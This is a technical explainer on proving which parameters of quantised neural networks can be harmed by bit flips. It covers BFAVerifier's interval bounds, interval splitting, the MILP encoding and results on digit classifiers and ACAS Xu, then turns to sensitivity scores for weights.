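Each parameter gets two intervals, one for the non-negative values it can take and one for the negative values. For a non-negative parameter and up to $n$ flips, the rules are:

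- **Sign bit unchanged.** Turning the $n$ highest 1s into 0s gives the smallest value. Turning the $n$ highest 0s into 1s gives the largest.
- **Sign bit flipped.** This uses up one flip and makes the value negative. Turning the $n - 1$ highest remaining 1s into 0s gives the smallest value, and turning the $n - 1$ highest remaining 0s into 1s gives the largest.

For a negative parameter the same rules apply, except that leaving the sign bit alone gives the negative interval and flipping it gives the non-negative one. If a number has fewer 1s or 0s than the rule calls for, all of them change. For the integer 85 (01010101), this gives:

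| Flips allowed | Non-negative interval | Negative interval | Flip combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 to 117 | −43 only | 8 |
| up to 2 | 5 to 125 | −107 to −11 | 36 |
| up to 4 | 0 to 127 | −127 to −1 | 162 |

If both proofs succeed at the first attempt, two runs replace 8, 36 or 162. The drawback is that the intervals include values no flip can produce. For example, the interval from 21 to 117 contains 97 integers, but flipping one bit of 85 can produce only seven of them.

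### Bounding an uncertain weight times a neuron

When a weight is an interval, SymPoly has to bound the product of two uncertain quantities, the weight $w$ and the neuron's output $h$. It adds a node for the product $wh$, connects that node to the next neuron with a weight of 1, and sets the weight of the original connection to 0. Everything else follows DeepPoly's rules.

Let $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$ be DeepPoly's lower and upper expressions for $h$, and let $w$ lie between $w_l$ and $w_u$. The bounds on the extra node depend on the sign of the weight:

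| Weight interval | Lower bound on $wh$ | Upper bound on $wh$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative ($w_l \ge 0$) | $w_l\,\underline{h}$ | $w_u\,\overline{h}$ |
| Never positive ($w_u \le 0$) | $w_l\,\overline{h}$ | $w_u\,\underline{h}$ |
| Either sign ($w_l < 0 < w_u$) | $w_l\,\overline{h}$ | $w_u\,\overline{h}$ |

The bounds are looser when the weight can have either sign, because the product can then be either a large positive or a large negative number. BFAVerifier avoids this by keeping the weight's non-negative and negative values in separate intervals.

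These formulas bound the multiplication and the ReLU together. Relaxing the ReLU first and then multiplying the result by the weight interval would be simpler, but it gives a larger shape. In the small network, the non-negative interval for $w$ runs from 0.21 to 1.17. At $x = 0$, the relaxed output can be as low as −1. Multiplying that by 1.17 gives −1.17, and the proof fails as it did for the baseline. But a true ReLU output is never negative, so its product with a non-negative weight is never negative, and $0.21z$ is a valid lower bound for every weight in the interval. This bound gives a margin of at least 1.1 − 0.21 = 0.89. The negative interval contains only −0.43 and gives a margin of at least 0.24. Two runs therefore prove the weight safe, which the baseline could not do in eight.

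A bias is simpler to handle because it is added to the sum. SymPoly uses the lower end of the bias's interval in the lower bound and the upper end in the upper bound, with no loss of precision.

First-layer weights multiply an input instead of a ReLU output. If the input $x$ is never negative, the product lies between $w_lx$ and $w_ux$, and if it is never positive, the two swap places. In both cases the bounds are exact for the given interval. If $x$ ranges from a negative $x_l$ to a positive $x_u$, SymPoly encloses the product between two straight lines:

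$$\frac{w_lx_u - w_ux_l}{x_u - x_l}\,x - \eta \;\le\; wx \;\le\; \frac{w_ux_u - w_lx_l}{x_u - x_l}\,x + \eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{x_ux_l\,(w_l - w_u)}{x_u - x_l}.$$

The proof in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper prints the slopes the wrong way round, so an implementation should use those in the main text.

### Splitting the interval when a proof fails

A narrower interval gives tighter bounds. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing, without numbers, of a first-layer weight that can have either sign. If both the input $x$ and the weight $w$ range from −1 to 1, for example, the true products fill a bow-tie shape that narrows to a point at $x = 0$, where the product is always 0.

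| Bounds on $wx$ | Area enclosed | Range at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| One weight interval, −1 to 1 | 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Two intervals, −1 to 0 and 0 to 1 | 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Exact shape | 2 | 0 only |

Splitting the interval once removes half of the excess area, and splitting it again would remove more. Splitting does not tighten the bounds on the product when the input cannot change sign, as with the pixels in Zhang and colleagues' digit classifiers, because those bounds are already exact. A narrower weight interval can still help in later layers, where it leaves fewer ReLUs with input ranges that span zero.

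BFAVerifier uses splitting whenever a proof fails:

1. It runs SymPoly on the parameter's non-negative interval. If the proof succeeds, that interval is finished.
2. If the proof fails, it cuts the interval at the midpoint. It then shrinks each half until it only just contains the flipped values that fall inside it.
3. It treats each half in the same way. If a piece with a single value in it fails, the parameter is unknown and the search stops.
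4. It does the same with the negative interval. The parameter counts as proved only if every piece of both intervals succeeds.

For 85 with one flip, the interval from 21 to 117 splits into 21 to 69 and 81 to 117. If the lower half fails too, the next split separates 21 from 69 and excludes the values between them. Zhang and colleagues call this a binary search, although it may have to check both halves.

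At worst, the search fails on all the larger intervals and then checks every flipped value separately, which takes nearly twice as many runs as the baseline. It still needs fewer runs overall because most parameters pass with one run per interval.

### Why no vulnerable parameter can be missed

Suppose some flip within the budget changes a parameter to $w'$ and breaks the property for an input $x'$ in the region. The interval rules guarantee that $w'$ lies in one of the parameter's two intervals. Zhang and colleagues prove that SymPoly's bounds enclose what the network computes for every weight in the interval and every input in the region, including $w'$ and $x'$. For that weight and input, the margin against some rival is zero or negative, so a valid lower bound on the margin cannot be positive and the proof must fail.

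Splitting does not change this, because one of the pieces always contains $w'$. Every piece that contains $w'$ fails, down to the single value, so the parameter goes on the list. $S$ therefore contains all of $V$, the set of vulnerable parameters, even if nobody finds the harmful input. This holds however loose the bounds are.

The proof depends on the deployed network matching the one analysed. Zhang and colleagues assume that only the parameters are quantised and that the network converts them back and calculates in floating point. Many embedded chips also round intermediate results to small integers, which the proof does not cover. BFAVerifier runs on GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describes GPUPoly as equally precise and faster on most networks. Floating-point arithmetic introduces small rounding errors of its own, so Zhang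 and colleagues switched on a GPUPoly setting that widens the bounds to allow for them.

SymPoly's formulas for the bounds also work with several uncertain parameters at once. The analysis is limited to one corrupted parameter because it lacks a way to group the billions of pairs so that each run covers many of them.

### Where the false alarms come from

False alarms can come from the ReLU relaxation or from interval values that no flip produces. In the full procedure, splitting eventually separates the real flipped values from the gaps between them. At a single value, SymPoly gives the same bounds as DeepPoly, so BFAVerifier can prove safe any parameter that the baseline can. The gaps therefore add runs but do not lengthen the list, unless an engineer switches splitting off or limits it to save time.

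The ReLU relaxation remains a source of error, and that error grows with the input region. For a single image, every weighted sum in the altered network is one number, so no ReLU has an input range that spans zero, and the analysis amounts to running that network once. Almost every parameter left on a single-image list should therefore be vulnerable. Rounding margins and ties can cause exceptions, and in whole-network tests with single images, the exact second stage cleared four of the 73 cases in which reachability analysis had left some parameters unproved. With a wider region, more ReLUs need the triangle relaxation, and the error from each one carries into later layers.

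Zhang and colleagues say that SymPoly's bounds are the best possible with two fixed lines per neuron. Tighter shapes exist, but they cite earlier work that found a general limit on how much relaxations of this kind can improve. They propose instead to combine SymPoly with branch and bound, which splits an uncertain ReLU into two cases, active and off, so that neither needs a triangle. Each split doubles the number of cases, so this would probably be worthwhile only for parameters that have already failed the faster test.

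### The comparison on digit classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared BFAVerifier with the one-run-per-flip baseline on 28 quantised digit classifiers, half with 4-bit and half with 8-bit parameters. The networks had between about 8,000 and 6 million parameters. They tested each network on the 60 input regions described earlier (20 images with three pixel variations each) and with the three flip budgets, for a total of 5,040 tasks.

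The baseline was too slow for all parameters, so they drew a random sample of 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer. The table shows the share of sampled parameters that both methods proved safe:

| Bits per parameter | Pixel variation | 1 flip | Up to 2 flips | Up to 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98.55% | 98.13% | 98.07% |
| 4 | 2 | 97.98% | 97.48% | 97.42% |
| 4 | 4 | 95.94% | 95.19% | 95.06% |
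| 8 | 0 | 99.03% | 98.59% | 98.41% |
| 8 | 2 | 98.41% | 97.89% | 97.66% |
| 8 | 4 | 96.19% | 95.43% | 95.11% |

The size of the region matters more than the number of flips. Going from a single image to a variation of 4 lowers the share of weights proved safe by about three percentage points, while going from one flip to four lowers it by at most about one. The 1% to 2% of weights left unproved for single images should be nearly all vulnerable. The extra 3% left unproved at the widest regions includes both weights that become vulnerable there and false alarms, which this experiment cannot distinguish.

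BFAVerifier proved safe every parameter that the baseline did, and up to 0.11% more. Zhang and colleagues explain that analyzing a whole interval can succeed where analyzing one value in it fails, because the interval changes the bounds on later neurons and occasionally tightens them. In the small network above, for example, the smallest weight in the interval gives the bound $0.21z$, which also holds for the flip to 117 and is tighter than DeepPoly's bound of $1.17z$.

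The main gain is speed:

| Bits per parameter | Baseline | BFAVerifier | BFAVerifier without repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.9 GPU hours | 14.2 GPU hours | 13.6 GPU hours |
| 8 | 488.2 GPU hours | 14.8 GPU hours | 14.0 GPU hours |

A run of SymPoly takes about as long as a run of DeepPoly, so the number of runs explains most of the difference in running time. Over the three flip budgets, the baseline needs 8 + 36 + 162 = 206 runs for each 8-bit parameter, and BFAVerifier needs at least six. The expected speed-up is therefore about 34, and the measured speed-up is 33. With 4-bit parameters, the baseline needs only 4 + 10 + 15 = 29 runs, so the expected speed-up is nearly 5, and the measured speed-up is just over 5. The advantage therefore comes from the number of values a parameter can take, and it is small for networks whose parameters have very few bits.

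Repeated halving adds only about 5% to the running time. Without it, up to 0.59% of the sampled parameters were left unproven, even though the baseline could prove them safe. Adding that many parameters to a list that contains about 5% of them would make the list roughly an eighth longer, and the system would have to protect every extra entry.

The percentages do not measure what share of a whole network is safe, because the sample overrepresents small layers. In the smallest classifier, about 95% of the parameters are first-layer weights, but these make up only 100 of the 440 sampled parameters. In the largest, the sample covers 1,110 of about 6 million parameters. The experiment is good evidence that BFAVerifier matches the baseline with much less computation, but the analysis has to check every parameter to produce a list that an engineer can rely on.

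### Other activation functions and layers

The method also works for networks that replace ReLU with sigmoid or tanh, which are smooth S-shaped functions. Sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, and tanh from −1 to 1. DeepPoly already bounds both with straight lines, and SymPoly again bounds the function and the uncertain weight together.

The lines depend on the neuron's input range. For inputs from 0 to 2, sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.88 and gradually flattens, so the straight line between the endpoints lies below the curve and serves as the lower bound. The upper bound is a line through the right endpoint with the curve's smallest slope on this range, about 0.105. At the left endpoint, this line is at about 0.67, while the true value is 0.5. If the weight lies between 1 and 3, SymPoly multiplies the lower line by 1 and the upper line by 3. Tanh needs more cases because its output changes sign at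 zero, and the signs of the output and the weight determine which end of the weight interval gives the lower bound.

For these functions, Zhang and colleagues use only reachability analysis. MILP requires piecewise linear functions, and approximating a smooth curve with linear pieces makes the second stage inexact. The resulting list still contains every vulnerable weight, but it may also include false alarms that an exact search would have removed.

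Zhang and colleagues rewrite a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer in which each shared weight appears several times. For example, a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 image uses each of its weights four times. Corrupting one weight changes all four copies in the same way, so the copies add no attack vectors.

The bounds get worse, and Zhang and colleagues expect a significant loss of precision on convolutional networks. SymPoly bounds each copy separately, so one copy can take the lowest value in the interval while another takes the highest, even though both are the same number in memory. If a later neuron subtracts two equal products of the same weight, the true result is 0, but the bounds allow anything up to the width of the interval in either direction. Halving the interval should recover most of this loss, since the copies must be equal once it shrinks to one value. This would take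 more runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no experiments on convolutional networks that show how many.

### Other number formats

When a network uses different numbers of bits in different layers, the interval for each parameter changes, but the rest of the analysis stays the same.

In floating-point networks, exponent flips make the intervals enormous. In the 32-bit format, for example, one flip can change 0.078125 to $1.25 \times 2^{124}$. Zhang and colleagues say that their method could handle such intervals in principle, but they do not know how well it would perform and leave that to future work. They also doubt that a proof is worth attempting, because an attacker can almost always compromise a floating-point network. They consider attacking or testing the network a more practical way to show where it is weak.

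If nearly every weight has an exponent bit that can ruin the output when flipped, a list proven to contain every vulnerable weight will include nearly all the weights in the network, so it will not help anyone decide which ones to protect.

### Related bounds from 2026

Since Zhang and colleagues published BFAVerifier in April 2025, other researchers have bounded the effect of weight changes in different ways. *NNV3* (2026) describes a toolbox for verifying neural networks that includes ModelStar, a method by Zubair, Johnson and colleagues. ModelStar lets the weights vary within intervals and bounds the resulting outputs. The bounds are exact when only one layer varies and the input is a single point, and sound but looser when several layers vary. ModelStar handles ordinary and two-dimensional convolutional layers.

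Unlike BFAVerifier, ModelStar can thus cover many simultaneous faults. But a sign flip moves an 8-bit weight by about half of its range, and if every weight in a layer could move that far, ModelStar could verify hardly any properties. It is probably more useful for small errors that affect many weights at once, such as drift in analog chips or flips in only the lowest bits.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that can break a network's robustness. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the weights change. According to the paper, some earlier guarantees are far less precise because they assume the worst possible change in every layer. A formula like this could serve as a quick first filter. If the largest change a bit flip can make to a weight is smaller than this minimum, the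 weight is safe and needs no reachability analysis. It is unclear how many weights would pass, since flipping a single high bit changes a weight by a large amount.

A simpler type of bound gives each parameter its own influence coefficient. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves one for a network that it constructs for a hardness proof. If $g_\theta$ is the network's output with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta'$ are the altered parameters, then

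$$\sup_x |g_{\theta'}(x) - g_\theta(x)| \le \sum_q c_q\,|\theta'_q - \theta_q|.$$

The left side is the largest change in the output for any input in the region, and $c_q$ is the influence coefficient of parameter $q$. In this network the coefficients range from 0 to 2, provided all parameters stay between −2 and 2. If an output must stay above a threshold, the fault is harmless when the intact network's output exceeds that threshold by more than the sum on the right. Because the contributions add up, the test covers any number of corrupted parameters at once, including the joint faults that BFAVerifier leaves out.

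The constructed network is designed to have small coefficients. In a trained network with many layers, a change in an early weight can grow at every later layer, so worst-case coefficients would usually be large. A list based on them would still contain every vulnerable weight and could cover several faults at once, but it would probably include most of the network.

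## Shortening the list and merging it over many inputs

The list from BFAVerifier's reachability stage covers one region of inputs and may include false alarms. An exact search can remove these, at least in small networks. Covering more inputs requires merging the lists from many regions.

### Turning flips into switches

Zhang and colleagues run the exact search with Gurobi, a commercial solver for MILP, in which every constraint must be linear. The solver looks for a counterexample: an input in the region and a fault in one listed parameter that together make the network choose the wrong class. If there is none, every parameter on the list is harmless for that region.

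The flips enter the problem as unknowns that can only be 0 or 1 and so act as switches. Let $w_i$ be a listed parameter and $w_i^1, \dots, w_i^K$ the values that the allowed flips can give it. For an 8-bit parameter, $K$ is 8, 36 or 162, depending on the flip budget. Each value has a switch $\delta_i^j$, and the network computes with

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \sum_{j=1}^{K} (w_i^j - w_i)\,\delta_i^j.$$

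With all switches off, the parameter keeps its original value, and with switch $j$ on, it becomes $w_i^j$. For $w_8 = -1$ in the 4-bit example network and one flip, this gives $\tilde{w}_8 = -1 - \delta_8^1 - 2\delta_8^2 - 4\delta_8^3 + 8\delta_8^4$. One more constraint covers the whole list:

$$\sum_i \sum_j \delta_i^j = 1.$$

Exactly one switch is on, so only one parameter changes. A list of 27 eight-bit parameters needs 216 switches for one bit flip and 4,374 for up to four.

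The altered weight multiplies a neuron's output $h$, which is also unknown because the input can vary, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Zhang and colleagues do not spell out this step, but a standard substitution handles it exactly. If $h$ lies between 0 and $H$, a new unknown $p$ replaces the product $\delta h$, with the constraints

$$0 \le p \le H\delta, \qquad h - H(1-\delta) \le p \le h.$$

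The first pair forces $p$ to be 0 when the switch is off, and the second pair forces $p$ to equal $h$ when the switch is on. This works because a flipped weight has only a few possible values.

Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative also gets a binary variable that indicates whether it is active or off. This lets the solver use the exact ReLU function instead of the triangle that encloses its graph, which removes the main source of false alarms.

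The last constraints express failure. Suppose class $g$ should win, with output $y_g$. Each rival class $i$ has a switch $\eta_i$ that is on exactly when the rival beats $g$. A rival with a lower number also wins ties, so its constraints are

$$y_g + M(\eta_i - 1) \;\le\; y_i \;<\; y_g + M\eta_i,$$

where $M$ is larger than any possible difference between two outputs. With $\eta_i = 1$, the left inequality requires $y_i \ge y_g$ and the right one always holds. With $\eta_i = 0$, the right one requires $y_i < y_g$. The condition $\sum_i \eta_i \ge 1$ then requires at least one rival to win.

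For a rival with a higher number, the left inequality becomes strict. The right one should then allow equality, but the paper prints it as strict too. As printed, an exact tie with such a rival rules out both settings of its switch, which could hide a counterexample in which a third class wins. This probably makes no difference in practice, because MILP solvers treat "less than" as "at most". The tool would then count such a tie as a failure, which can cause a false alarm but not a missed failure.

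### Checking parameters one at a time

The encoding lets the solver check whether any parameter on the list can break the property. If the solver proves that none can, every parameter on the list is a false alarm. If it finds a counterexample, it has confirmed that one parameter is vulnerable but has not decided the others. Zhang and colleagues stop there, because they want to know only whether the network has a vulnerable parameter.

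An engineer can remove individual false alarms by running the solver once per listed parameter, keeping the switches of all the others off. The parameters with a counterexample are then exactly $V$. The paper does not describe this step, but it follows from the definition of $V$ for $m = 1$.

It can be faster to keep the joint question and remove each confirmed parameter before asking again. For the list {$w_6$, $w_7$, $w_8$} in the 4-bit network at input (1, 1), the solver might first find the flip that turns $w_8$ into 7. With $w_8$ removed, it finds the flip that turns $w_6$ into −8. With both removed, it finds no solution, so $w_7$ is a false alarm. This method needs one run for each vulnerable parameter and a final run that clears the rest, so it saves runs if the list contains two or more false alarms.

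If the solver runs out of time on a parameter, the parameter has to stay on the list. The list may then be longer than necessary, but it still contains every vulnerable parameter. Protection therefore doesn't require the exact stage, and an engineer can stop once checking the remaining entries would take more resources than protecting them.

None of this applies when two parameters are corrupted. At (1, 1), checking $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately would mark both as safe, but flipping both sign bits together changes the class.

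### Digit classifiers on single images

Zhang and colleagues applied both stages to every parameter of 12 small digit classifiers, which have six designs in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. They reached a definite answer in all 2,160 tasks. Their detailed results for the 8-bit versions cover 20 single images per network and one flipped bit:

| Hidden layers × neurons | Parameters | Images proved safe by reachability | Images proved safe by MILP | Images with a harmful flip |
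|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Reachability left 73 of the 120 cases open, and the solver found a real counterexample in 69 of the open cases. This shows only that each of those 69 lists has at least one vulnerable parameter, but most of the other entries are probably vulnerable too, because single-image lists contain few false alarms. The exact stage also adds little time. The solver took less than a second, while reachability took between 30 seconds and 6 minutes per image.

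The paper gives the length of the lists only as percentages. Reachability proved an average of 99.9% of parameters safe in four of the six networks, 99.7% in the 3 × 10 network and 99.2% in the 5 × 10 network. That leaves about 27 of 26,620 parameters per image in the 3 × 30 network, which is one of the four, and 68 of 8,500 in the 5 × 10 network.

The figure of 27 is probably too high, because the percentages appear to be cut off after the first decimal. In the 3 × 50 network, reachability proved every parameter safe for 19 of the 20 images. An average of 99.9% would then require more than 900 unproved parameters on the last image, all of them false alarms, since the solver cleared that image as well. The true average was much more likely about 99.99%, so an entry of 99.9% is best read as "at most 0.1% left unproved".

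Zhang and colleagues give 0.01% as an example of the share of parameters that might need protection, not as a measured result. That would be about three parameters in the 3 × 30 network and less than one in the 5 × 10 network. Some of the lists may be that short, but the one for the 5 × 10 network is roughly 70 to 80 times longer. Each list also covers only a single image, which is the easiest case.

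Larger networks were not consistently safer. No single flip was harmful for any image in the 3 × 50 and 5 × 30 networks, while the 5 × 50 network, the largest of the six, had at least one harmful flip for every image. This could be an accident of training, since there was only one 8-bit network per design.

### Collision avoidance

Zhang and colleagues tested the 55 combinations of ACAS Xu network and rule with all three flip budgets, which makes 165 tasks. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,300 parameters. The last column below converts the paper's percentages into counts, again as upper limits:

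| Situation and required advice | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful fault found | Timed out | Average list length, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead, weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 27 |
| Aircraft ahead, weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 13 |
| Aircraft ahead, strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 13 |
| Aircraft ahead, strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 40 |
| Aircraft near, from the left, strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 266 |
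| Aircraft far away, clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 67 |

Reachability proved 11 tasks safe, and the solver proved another three. The solver found a harmful fault in 133 tasks and reached its one-hour limit on 18. Reachability took about six minutes per task, while the solver averaged between 4 seconds and nearly 4 minutes, depending on the rule.

In at least 120 of the 123 tasks with another aircraft ahead or nearby, a fault in a single parameter could change the required advice. This was much less common when the other aircraft was distant. The result is a strong reason to protect these networks, and doing so looks feasible because reachability analysis proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, depending on the rule.

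Repeatedly halving the weight intervals helped more here than in the sampled digit tests. For the rule with the longest list, it raised the share proved safe from 97.4% to 98.0%, which removed about 80 entries from the list. Across all six rules, it cut timeouts from 25 to 18, since a shorter list leaves fewer switches for the solver to check.

### Which layers the parameters are in

Zhang and colleagues found a higher proportion of vulnerable parameters in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks than in the later ones. In the small digit classifiers, tested on single images with one flip, the middle layers were the most vulnerable. Biases were much safer in the digit classifiers than in the ACAS Xu networks. All these counts come from the reachability stage, so they may include false alarms.

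They suggest that early layers matter in ACAS Xu because they extract the features that later layers depend on, and that the middle layers of the digit classifiers have little redundancy to compensate for errors. They tested neither explanation, and a simpler one may account for part of the difference. Most of a digit image is black, and a first-layer weight that multiplies a black pixel adds nothing to the sum, even if a flip changes the weight greatly. Most first-layer weights are therefore harmless in a test on one image.

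Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the early layers first in one case and the middle layers in the other. Neither pattern is a safe guide for a different network, so an engineer who can compute the list should use it instead.

### Wider regions and larger networks

The 3 × 100 and 5 × 100 digit classifiers have 109,700 and 129,900 parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran 360 tasks on each, half with 4-bit and half with 8-bit parameters. Here are the results for both designs together:

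| Pixel variation | Tasks | Proved safe by reachability | Proved safe by MILP | Harmful fault found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 239 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 240 | 228 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 125 | 16 | 11 | 88 |

The solver timed out in 34 tasks for the 3 × 100 network and 54 for the 5 × 100 network. The preprint lists 360 solved tasks for the 3 × 100 network, but its own columns add up to 326 (302 proved by reachability, 14 proved by MILP and 10 with a harmful fault), which matches the more detailed results in the same paper.

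For single images, the list is empty in 239 of 240 tasks, so there is almost nothing to protect. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger networks are more robust, but the 5 × 50 network does not fit that pattern. According to the captions of the paper's tables, the small networks were also quantised during training and the large ones afterwards, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training method.

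The lists grow quickly as the region widens. For the 8-bit networks with a pixel variation of 4 and up to four flips, reachability proved an average of 99.4% of parameters safe, leaving 600 to 700 per task. But 18 of the 40 tasks had empty lists, so the other 22 averaged more than a thousand entries each. With 162 flipped values per parameter, a list of that length gives the solver over 160,000 switches. The solver timed out in 18 of those 22 tasks.

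False alarms also become more common as the variation grows. Among the tasks the solver settled, every entry on the list was a false alarm in 4 of 12 at a variation of 2 and in 16 of 27 at a variation of 4. When Zhang and colleagues raised the time limit to four hours, the solver settled more tasks, and the number of proofs grew faster than the number of harmful faults. The exact stage is thus most useful on wide regions, where it is also slowest. Its average time ranged from 5 to 25 minutes at a variation of 4, compared with a few seconds at a variation of 2.

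The 3 × 100 network also has sigmoid and tanh versions, for which only the reachability stage is available. That stage proved 347 of 360 tasks for sigmoid and 311 of 360 for tanh, and left the rest undecided. An engineer would have to protect every parameter on those lists.

### Merging the lists

Each list applies to only one region. To protect a network on several regions, the engineer has to protect the union of their lists, meaning every parameter that appears on at least one of them. If each list contains every vulnerable parameter for its own region, the union contains every parameter that is vulnerable in any of those regions.

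The length of the union depends on how much the lists overlap. Suppose 20 regions of the 3 × 30 network each give a list of 27 parameters. The union then has between 27 entries (0.1% of the network), if all the lists are identical, and 540 (2%), if no two lists share an entry. Zhang and colleagues report every region separately and publish no union, so their results do not show where a real network would fall in this range.

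In the 4-bit network, two inputs can have completely different lists of vulnerable weights. At (1, 1), the vulnerable weights are $w_6$ and $w_8$. At (−1, 1), both hidden neurons equal 0.4 and the network chooses class 2, mainly because of $h_1$. Checking all 32 single-bit flips by hand for this input gives $w_1$ and $w_2$, which feed $h_1$. A flip in either weight can switch $h_1$ off. The union of the two lists contains half of the network's weights. Adding (−1, −1) does not change the union because no single flip is harmful for that input.

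In image classifiers, merging the lists from more images is likely to add many new first-layer weights, since different digits light up different pixels. The lists probably overlap more for weights near the output, because every image passes through the same few neurons there.

The engineer can estimate how complete the union is by counting the parameters that appear on exactly one list and dividing by the number of regions. This gives the average number of entries that one region added to the others, and therefore roughly how many another region of the same kind would add. The estimate is 0 for 20 identical lists of 27 entries, and 540/20 = 27 for 20 lists of that length that share nothing. In the second case, analysing the first 20 regions would probably do little to cover a 21st. This is a statistical check, not a proof, and it assumes that the engineer chose the regions at random from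 realistic inputs.

A network that must follow several safety rules also needs the union of their lists. One of the ACAS Xu networks was tested under three rules, two that require a strong right turn and one that requires "clear of conflict". If its lists had the maximum average lengths in the table above (40, 266 and 67), their union would have between 266 and 373 entries, or 2.0% to 2.8% of the network. The union can't be shorter than the longest list, so it usually makes sense to shorten that list first.

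Merging also changes the best way to use the exact stage. A counterexample in any one region keeps a parameter in the union, so the engineer can skip checking that parameter in the other regions. To remove a parameter, the solver has to rule out a counterexample in every region whose list includes it. Parameters on only one list therefore take the least computation to remove.

### How far the proofs scale

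The largest networks on which Zhang and colleagues completed most of their tasks within an hour have about 130,000 parameters. Their method failed at that time limit on every network with a million or more parameters. On the 3 × 512 network, which has about 1.2 million parameters, one task with a single flip and a pixel variation of 2 took about 14 hours.

The one-hour limit suits thousands of experiments, but an engineer preparing one product could wait longer. Twenty regions at 14 hours each would take nearly 12 days on the same hardware. The reachability analysis treats each parameter separately, so several graphics cards could share the work. Producing a proven list for a network with a few million parameters therefore seems possible, at least without the exact stage, though it would take a lot of computation.

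The method is much further from handling language models. A small one with a billion parameters is nearly 8,000 times the size of the 5 × 100 classifier. If reachability accounts for most of the 14 hours, the 3 × 512 network needed about 0.04 seconds per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters would take about 16 months for one region. But each run would also go through a network more than 800 times larger than the 3 × 512 one, and if the time per run grew in proportion, the total would exceed a thousand years on one card. Faster hardware and many cards would shorten this, but not enough to make it practical.

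Computing time is one obstacle, and the attention layers of language models are another. These layers multiply computed values by each other, and Zhang and colleagues give no bounds for such products. For models of this size, engineers have to use sensitivity scores, which rank weights by estimated damage but give no guarantee about the lowest-ranked ones.

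## Ranking weights and layers when proof is out of reach

An engineer computes a sensitivity score for every weight, then protects as many of the highest-scoring weights as the budget allows. Some scores take little enough computation to use on a model with billions of weights. Most scores are designed for average accuracy, not for a property that must hold for every input in a region.

### Flipping each bit and measuring the damage

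The most direct way to score a bit is to flip it, measure how much accuracy the network loses on a test set, and then restore it. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, did this for every bit of every 32-bit floating-point parameter in eight classifiers of handwritten digits. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. In seven of the networks, between 45% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in the eighth, 99% were.

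For $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits and $N$ test inputs, this method takes $K \times Q \times N$ runs of the network. Hong and colleagues estimated that VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would take 942 days on their computing cluster. So for VGG16 and four other large classifiers, they tested on a tenth of the validation images, flipped only the top exponent bit, and drew 20,000 parameters at random. For VGG16, that cuts the work from about 220 trillion runs to 100 million per sample. Between 41% and 49% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable. A random sample can estimate how many parameters are vulnerable, but it doesn't identify the ones outside the sample, so it can't produce a complete list of parameters to protect.

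The full tests also showed which flips do the harm:

- **Bit position.** Almost all the damage came from exponent bits, above all the top one. The next three exponent bits mattered little, because in weights of ordinary size they are already 1.
- **Direction.** Every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, there were 28,902 harmful flips in that direction and none in the other. Turning an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, and most weights lie between −1 and 1, so they have little to lose.
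- **Sign of the weight.** Positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones. A huge negative weight usually pushes a neuron's sum below zero, where ReLU replaces it with zero and stops the error. The first and last layers were exceptions. The network with 99% vulnerable parameters used PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through.

Hong and colleagues also found that limiting the neurons' outputs greatly reduces the share of vulnerable parameters. In AlexNet, another image classifier, they capped every output at 6, which lowered the share from 47% to 2.8% but reduced the accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap to the largest output seen in normal use kept the original accuracy and left 5.3% of the sampled parameters vulnerable. An engineer who has to keep floating-point weights should probably add such caps before ranking weights or layers.

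Quantisation had an even larger effect. In an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, none of the 62,600 parameters was vulnerable. The network may still need protection, because the test counted only single flips that reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

### What the cheaper scores estimate

Faster scores avoid rerunning the network for every flip. Most use the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all weights. If $g$ is the gradient for a weight and a flip changes that weight by $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly $g\delta$.

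The value of $\delta$ depends on how memory stores the weight. In a floating-point number, flipping the sign bit turns $w$ into $-w$, a change of $-2w$, so the estimated damage is proportional to $|wg|$, the size of the gradient times the weight. In an 8-bit two's complement number, flipping the sign bit always moves the weight by 128 steps. A weight of 120 becomes −8, which is close to zero, while a weight of 3 becomes −125. Within a layer, the estimated damage is therefore proportional to $|g|$ alone.

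| Score | Formula | Work | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured damage | accuracy lost after the flip | $K \times Q \times N$ runs | $N$ labelled inputs |
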